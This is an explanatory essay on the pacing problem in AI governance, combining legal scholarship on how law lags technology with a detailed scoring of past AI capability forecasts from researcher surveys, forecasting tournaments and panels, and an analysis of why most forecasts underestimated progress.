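# The pacing problem in AI governance: when AI capabilities outrun the assumptions behind policy and risk estimates

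## What the pacing problem is

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions that oversee it. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) traces complaints about such gaps through legal writing on railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. People now make the same complaint about artificial intelligence (AI), where it is more pressing because many rules and risk estimates depend on a capability assumption, which is a belief, as of a certain date, about what AI systems can or cannot do. Such beliefs have often gone out of date within months.

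The collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) sets out the general idea. In the chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, law professor Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He points to deadlocked legislatures, agencies that rarely manage to revise their regulations, and slow court cases. As a result, he argues, some problems fall under increasingly obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight at all. His suggested remedies range from faster rulemaking and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, to softer approaches such as industry self-regulation.

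Marchant supports the claim about technology with exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Larry Downes had already written in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls this the best account of the problem. But legal problems don't double just because the number of transistors does, and evidence about how rules fail is more useful than the slogan.

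One of Marchant's cases hardly involves new technology. The US Congress tied a set of clean-air duties to the ozone limit then in force and treated that limit as fixed, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it periodically. Congress made no provision for a different limit, so once the agency changed the number, enforcing the old duties made no sense.

The US antitrust case against Google is an AI example of the pacing problem. The Justice Department sued in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024, when large language models were already changing how people look things up online, and the remedy came only in 2025. *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy that treats regulatory inertia as a drag on the economy, quotes Mehta's remark that generative AI "changed the course of this case."

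### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge anticipated the idea in his 1980 work on the social control of technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains his view that people can still steer a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow."

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies are easy to change, but their effects come to light only as firms put them into products, sell them at scale and embed them in social and economic life. That same process makes the technologies harder to change. Better foresight would help a little, but Collingridge put more weight on making decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units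 to a few very large ones, and watching for a technology becoming entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work.

The pacing problem is closely related to what AI policy calls the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term for the choice policymakers face when capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

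The problem is worse for AI than in Collingridge's account, where knowledge of a technology only grows over time. Some of what people learn about AI goes out of date, because a finding about last year's system may not hold for this year's. Waiting to learn more therefore helps less.

### Terms for what AI can do

Much of the policy argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because someone releases a better one.

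Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but a benchmark score can be hard to relate to anything a legislator cares about. A time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A time horizon means little without its success rate, because a model that finishes half of all two-hour tasks may be dependable only on much shorter ones.

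These figures depend on both the model and elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra computation and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A tester who writes a poor prompt and provides no tools measures only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), while inference compute is the computation the model uses afterwards, when it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more inference compute on intermediate steps brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same trained model can therefore do different things with different amounts of inference compute, so a statement about what it can do is incomplete unless it gives the amount.

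Policymakers cannot measure systems that do not exist yet, so they have to use forecasts. Some come from AI researchers and others from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.

### Three failures under one name

People use "the pacing problem" for at least three failures that need different fixes: a missing rule, a rule that rests on outdated assumptions about AI capabilities, and evidence that is out of date.

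The pacing problem is easiest to see where a rule is missing. In 2025, twelve AI companies issued new or revised safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle the dangers of more powerful future systems. But Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legally required. In many places, no rule required a developer to write such a framework.

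An outdated capability assumption is harder to spot, because the rule exists and companies comply with it. Some AI laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, on the premise that training compute tracks what a model can do. That premise weakens as more of the improvement comes from techniques applied after the initial training, a trend that Bengio and colleagues describe. A law that is still in force and clearly written may then cover the wrong models.

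Old evidence can cause harm before anyone drafts a rule. Evidence age is the time between measuring an AI system and making a decision based on that measurement, and in AI even a short gap can matter. In the same February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An official who used the year-old figure that month would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of about three, possibly more. The newer figure soon became outdated too. By the end of 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two statements, but half an hour is no longer a sensible basis for planning.

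Estimates of AI capabilities can also be too high. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Anyone who inferred general competence from the science results would have overestimated these systems.

Most of the public debate is about missing rules. Changes in AI capabilities are more directly relevant to outdated assumptions and old evidence, which are the problems that new measurements can help fix.

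### Whether speed is the right diagnosis

The main scholarly objection to the pacing problem is that it misidentifies the cause. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that people who want the law to "keep up" rarely define keeping up, and that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder, and the latest model of car is subject to the ordinary rules of the road. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, adds that talk of law losing a race overstates the problem, since the legal difficulties caused by technological change are relatively rare and quite specific. A Massachusetts court, for example, had little trouble deciding whether a typed name at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on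 telegrams.

On this account, the problem arises when a particular rule stops fitting the conditions around it. Bennett Moses sorts the cases into four kinds: new conduct may need a rule of its own, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, the rule may cover too much or too little, or the premise that justified the rule may no longer hold.

That last kind is very close to an outdated capability assumption. Rules rest on assumptions about what is possible, many of them unstated. Traffic law, for example, limits how fast a car may go but not how high, because cars do not fly. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a wife's child was legitimate if she lived with her husband and he was not impotent. This was reasonable when the husband's absence or impotence was the only obvious way to know that he was not the father. From the 1930s, litigants could offer blood tests as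 evidence, and California changed the rule in 1980.

Better drafting can only partly solve the pacing problem. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A lawmaker could instead set a maximum stopping distance, which would treat all kinds of brakes alike. But a future car that saved lives by bouncing harmlessly off obstacles would fail the test, because the rule is still based on the assumption that safety comes from stopping. A rule general enough to avoid this problem, such as "act so as to preserve human life", would give manufacturers no usable guidance.

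Kaminski (2021) argues in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* that lawmakers debate a rule with a typical situation in mind. Kaminski calls this situation the "imagined regulatory scene", a phrase taken from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. People's use of a new technology can change that scene enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

The objection is strong against complaints about missing rules. Criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, for example, but both were already crimes. Still, some gaps are real, and delay in closing them does harm. Bennett Moses gives an example from the American railways. Train brakes already existed in 1890, but only 16,287 of that year's 94,787 new freight cars had them. In 1891 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress about the "fearful death rate" among railway employees, but Congress did not make certain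 safety equipment compulsory until 1893.

Bennett Moses has the better diagnosis for outdated assumptions. If a threshold on training compute no longer separates the models its drafters meant to separate, re-enacting the same test faster would achieve nothing. But speed still matters, because the share of time a rule is out of date depends on how long revision takes compared with how long the rule's assumptions hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that revising a rule takes three years and starts on the day its assumption fails. If each assumption holds for thirty years, the rule is out of date for three years in every thirty-three, or about 9% of the time. If each assumption holds for one year, the rule is out of date for three years in every four. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the revised rule reflects the facts on the day it takes effect. If the drafters rely on evidence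 gathered at the start of the revision, a one-year assumption will have failed long before the new rule applies.

Bennett Moses accepts some of this, noting that because legislatures are slow, it can be undesirable for them to step in early, while a technology is still changing.

The objection is weakest when policy relies on old evidence. Seeing that a rule no longer fits requires knowing present conditions, and a measurement from eighteen months ago can only show whether the rule fitted then. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland makes the related point that regulations often address a snapshot of a technology that is already moving away from the concepts in the text, and that principles cannot work well when the facts are misunderstood. It is fair to call this failure a problem of speed, but the slow part is measurement, which a country could speed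 up without passing laws faster.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the belief that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking, and treats the law itself as a threat to the future. A reader could accept both claims and still want current measurements of AI capabilities, because the case for leaving an old law alone also depends on what AI systems can now do.

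## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Policymakers who want a rule to stay useful as AI improves have to guess what future systems will be able to do. Since 2016, researchers have collected such guesses in several large forecasting exercises, and many can now be scored because their target dates have passed. Most of these underestimated the pace of progress, above all in mathematics. Some were about right, and a few well-known predictions expected faster progress than occurred.

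### Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person asked about HLMI gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Other respondents answered a similar-sounding question about when machines could take over every occupation.

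| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the last round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and small corrections to the code later moved it to 2060.

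The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Nobody can check these forecasts until HLMI arrives, but the 2022 and 2023 dates can't both be good estimates.

The occupations column is a reason to distrust all these dates as absolute estimates. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet in 2024 respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and do not know what accounts for it. Smaller changes in wording also matter. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when they had to give a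 probability for a given year. Any single date quoted from these surveys therefore depends on the question's wording. Changes between survey rounds are more informative, because Grace kept the wording nearly constant.

The narrower milestones in the surveys are easier to score. Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*, not long after ChatGPT came out. The 2016 panel did well and erred equally in both directions, predicting six milestones too late and six too early. It expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander says it did. It also expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened when Alexander wrote.

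The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did far worse. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones had happened, all before the panel's median date. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus beat top human players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey ended, though respondents had put them between four and ten years away. The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

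The 2022 results suggest that the 2016 panel was luckier than it first appeared. Over those six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later, so respondents were partly picking dates a comfortable number of years away, and such forecasts are right only in some years. Even after ChatGPT, researchers changed their forecasts for individual tasks much less than their forecasts for HLMI. Among the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

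The largest error measurable so far is in mathematics. One task was to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The 2023 respondents put this 27 years away, in about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) gives the median answer from December 2024 as about 2054. The forecast for this task therefore moved about four years later, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved five years earlier. The four-year shift may be noise, since only about 250 people estimated each task in 2023, but it gives no sign that researchers saw the result coming.

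AI reached the milestone 21 months later, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a group of 10,000 AI agents that ran on an unreleased model and were directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

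The developer hadn't forecast the result either. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had the model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems on September 1, and its researcher Noam Brown later said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Credit for the result is disputed, though settling the dispute would hardly change the date of the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both companies' AI tools, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

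Using 2026 as the date may understate the forecasters' error. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, solving a Millennium problem may already have been feasible in late 2025.

The December 2024 round also shows that survey results can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts released it in September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof, so one of the median dates in the newest survey of the series was already about 28 years too late. The survey sampled researchers from publication venues where frontier AI companies now publish less, so those companies' researchers were probably underrepresented. Only 10% of the people invited replied.

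### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know their field, but most have no particular practice in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that brought together people with each kind of skill. Over four months of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

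By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI test results. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
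| Score reached on MMLU (questions across academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor. The four outcomes together are stronger evidence. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But general progress in language models raised all the scores at once, so it is fairer to count one large misjudgement than four separate ones.

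The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

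Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

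This comparison pools questions about AI with questions about weapons and energy, and many of those concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. A mechanical rule does well on such questions for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that extrapolating from past data would have predicted AI better than experts did, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

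### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year, at least on benchmarks. The AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with the organisers. The sample was unrepresentative, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and on X. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

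| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
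| Cybench (professional security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
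| Share of Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the outcome, but it was easier to make than the starting score of 2.0% suggests. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% by the end of 2024, and the organisers added the new reference numbers several weeks after the survey opened. A forecast of 40% from a base of 24% is still good. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from one model's results on five of the seven tasks. The best systems may have scored higher, in which case respondents slightly underestimated progress there too.

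Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were about seven points too high. Some had reasoned that scores climb quickly towards saturation once models are making good progress on a benchmark, which is often true. Epoch AI found that models had, between them, solved 87% of the problems, so a score near the forecast was possible and the overshoot may be partly chance. Cybench was the clear miss among the benchmarks, with forecasts 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to hold back alarming results.

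The respondents forecast the companies' revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. They expected $16 billion, and the companies reached almost twice that. Part of the error came from the organisers' outdated starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A figure for December would have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold from the corrected figure. Even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

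Respondents also gave only a 30% chance to the higher risk level for biological and related weapons. OpenAI's models did reach that level, though by the company's own classification, not a count of harms. A 30% forecast is a mild error for a single event, but the reasoning behind it was more mistaken, because many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI dropped a fourth risk category, persuasion, from its framework before the end of the year, so the question about it could not be resolved.

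The respondents overestimated public concern, perhaps because of their own preoccupations. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's main problem, but the actual figure was about a third of that. A few had forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to draw public attention soon.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The institute questions the same people repeatedly, which lets it track how their views change.

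The panel's early forecasts were too low. Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Months earlier, the AI Digest's mostly junior respondents had forecast a higher score for the end of 2025, a full year sooner. The actual top score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

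The panellists' economic forecasts were also too low, though by less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion in July of that year.

Medians hide a good deal of disagreement within the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the panel's 2025 answers on whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. A 30% chance by 2040 is roughly what someone would give if they expected a solution in the 2050s, as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey did. An official who read only an average would not have known that some of the panel took an early solution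 seriously.

By spring 2026, the time between a forecast and its outcome had become very short. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). When the survey opened, the best result measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was about 1.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

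The figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December. It was still below the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, but they had expected an increase of 1.9 hours over roughly eight months, and more than four-fifths of that increase had come in eighteen days.

By this point, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to reach a reliable eight-hour time horizon by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public in 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact on society about twice as much as experts had. Their caution in 2022 therefore doesn't show that good forecasters are always cautious about AI.

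Both groups still expected the most general abilities to take a long time. The institute described an AI system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all useful non-physical work in every occupation, for no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

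### Todd's scoring of the last eighteen months

Todd's October 2026 review is less formal than the other exercises but covers more kinds of forecaster. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

Todd's own record fits the pattern. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd had also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Technology executives make many predictions, so a single correct one is weak evidence of skill, but it does show that people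 could have considered the possibility at the time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, was more accurate than most forecasts in Todd's review, though many readers in 2025 had thought it extreme. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue grew faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario describes the path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation, so events could be expected to run somewhat behind it.

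Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in a March 2025 article that AI might match humans generally by 2030. Todd also picked the forecasts to review and graded that article's informal numbers by personal judgement. The overall verdict is credible because of the published numbers for FrontierMath and revenue, which don't depend on Todd's views, selection or grading.

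### Predictions that ran ahead of AI

The best-known error in the other direction is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists now, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that the 2016 remark was too broad, concerned only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

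Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole occupation from a forecast about what AI could do with scans. Radiologists also carry out procedures, choose which scans to order and discuss results with other doctors, and a hospital needs someone to be responsible for the diagnosis. Overestimating AI capabilities can do as much damage as underestimating them. A health ministry that had followed his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

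Some company leaders' forecasts have also missed by much more than Todd's rule allows. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began offering paid rides without anyone in the driver's seat in June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and an employee in the passenger seat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that may have been true of some teams at AI companies, but not of software in general. Todd's rule fits Amodei's forecast far better than Musk's. The rule is based on eighteen months of unusually fast AI progress, and it may not work in slower periods or for self-driving cars.

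Progress in 2026 was also uneven. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on the future of AI, scored ten predictions it had made in mid-January. They covered five areas, each with an easier task that AI was given about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one given about a 20% chance. By mid-August, several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, and a model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours with no special training. But there was no known case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, one of the easier tasks, and an AI-planned wedding for 100 guests looked well out of reach.

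Overall, the author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but cautioned that tasks which are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. This applies to nearly every exercise described above, because forecasting questions need clear outcomes, so organisers favour benchmarks, competitions and published revenue over work whose quality is hard to judge. The record is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated AI on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that they did so on messy ones.

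Cautious forecasts have so far been right about the economy as a whole. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them at the time, finds that there has been none. Someone who correctly predicted the mathematics results and inferred that most jobs would soon disappear would have been wrong about employment, which is the part that matters to a labour ministry.

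### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The tournament's organisers also hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run judgement to trust, since estimates of existential risk by 2100 cannot be checked for decades. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

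The test's design partly explains this. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so the scores gave little reason to prefer either group. The scores also came from 38 questions on topics ranging from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and skill at predicting hydrogen prices is weak evidence that someone understands AI.

People who disagree about the distant future often agree about next year. Two forecasters can both expect AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad even if only one of them thinks advanced AI will be easy to control. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants had to work together to find the questions with answers by 2030 that would most shift their views, which suggests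 that most near-term questions would not shift them much.

Similarly, respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later. They did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing may predict rapid gains on them and still expect HLMI to take decades.

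Without a correlation, sceptics can't use the superforecasters' general track record to dismiss the experts' higher risk estimates, and worried experts can't conclude from the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold that the superforecasters' risk estimates are too low by a similar factor. A link may still exist, since 38 short-run questions are a small sample. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

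Readers can still check the reasons behind a particular estimate. If someone estimated a low risk because they thought AI was decades away from solving Olympiad problems, the 2025 gold-medal result removed that reason, no matter how accurate they were on the other 37 questions.

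## Why most capability forecasts ran late

In several surveys, forecasters gave reasons as well as numbers. Their answers point to six overlapping causes, which explain delays ranging from months to decades. Part of the apparent lateness also comes from scoring forecasts too soon.

### Reading scores on a straight line

On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and much larger than going from 10% to 12%. It is therefore a mistake, though a natural one, to see a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year and expect another gain of about two points the next year. Todd admits to a version of this mistake.

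Log-odds measure this. If a model solves a share p of the problems, its odds are p/(1−p), the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

| Change in score | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 |

Progress should be steadier on a scale of model ability than in percentage points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several benchmarks using item response theory, which puts models' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability grows by a constant amount each year, the log-odds do too, and the percentage score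 follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions follows this curve only roughly.

On the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, for example, the top score rose from 2% shortly before the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. In log-odds, that is an increase of about 3.5, from −3.89 to −0.38. Another increase of the same size would bring the log-odds to 3.14, or a score of about 96%, at the end of 2026. Adding another 38.7 percentage points instead would give only 79%. The top score had reached 94% by September 2026.

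This close fit makes the method look more reliable than it is. Two points always lie on a line, so they can't show whether progress was steady. The 2% was also out of date before 2024 ended, because OpenAI reported 24% for its o3 model that December. Starting from 24%, the step over 2025 shrinks to 0.78, and an equal step predicts only 60% for the end of 2026, while a straight line predicts 57%. Epoch AI got at most about 18.7% for o3 in its own tests, and starting from that score raises the 60% to 67%. With the later starting point, then, the choice of scale hardly matters, and both methods predict results far below what happened.

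Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 12, 2026 update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly similar. Some of the climb from 40.7% to 94% therefore came from corrections to the test.

Log-odds are still a useful check on the common intuition that a low score means a distant goal. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the second survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked in August and September whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Several sceptical panellists pointed out that models solved less than 10% of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4.

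A forecaster in late 2025 also had a more direct clue. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that by October, 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once by some model, although the best single score at the end of the year was about 41%. Problems that some model sometimes solves are good candidates for those the next model will solve reliably.

### Old starting points

Most people forecast by taking the latest figure they have and adjusting it, so an outdated figure makes their forecast too low. The AI Digest survey for 2025 shows how large this effect can be, because o3's results came out after some people had answered. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. The overall median of 40% looks almost perfect, but it combines the low early forecasts with the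 high later ones.

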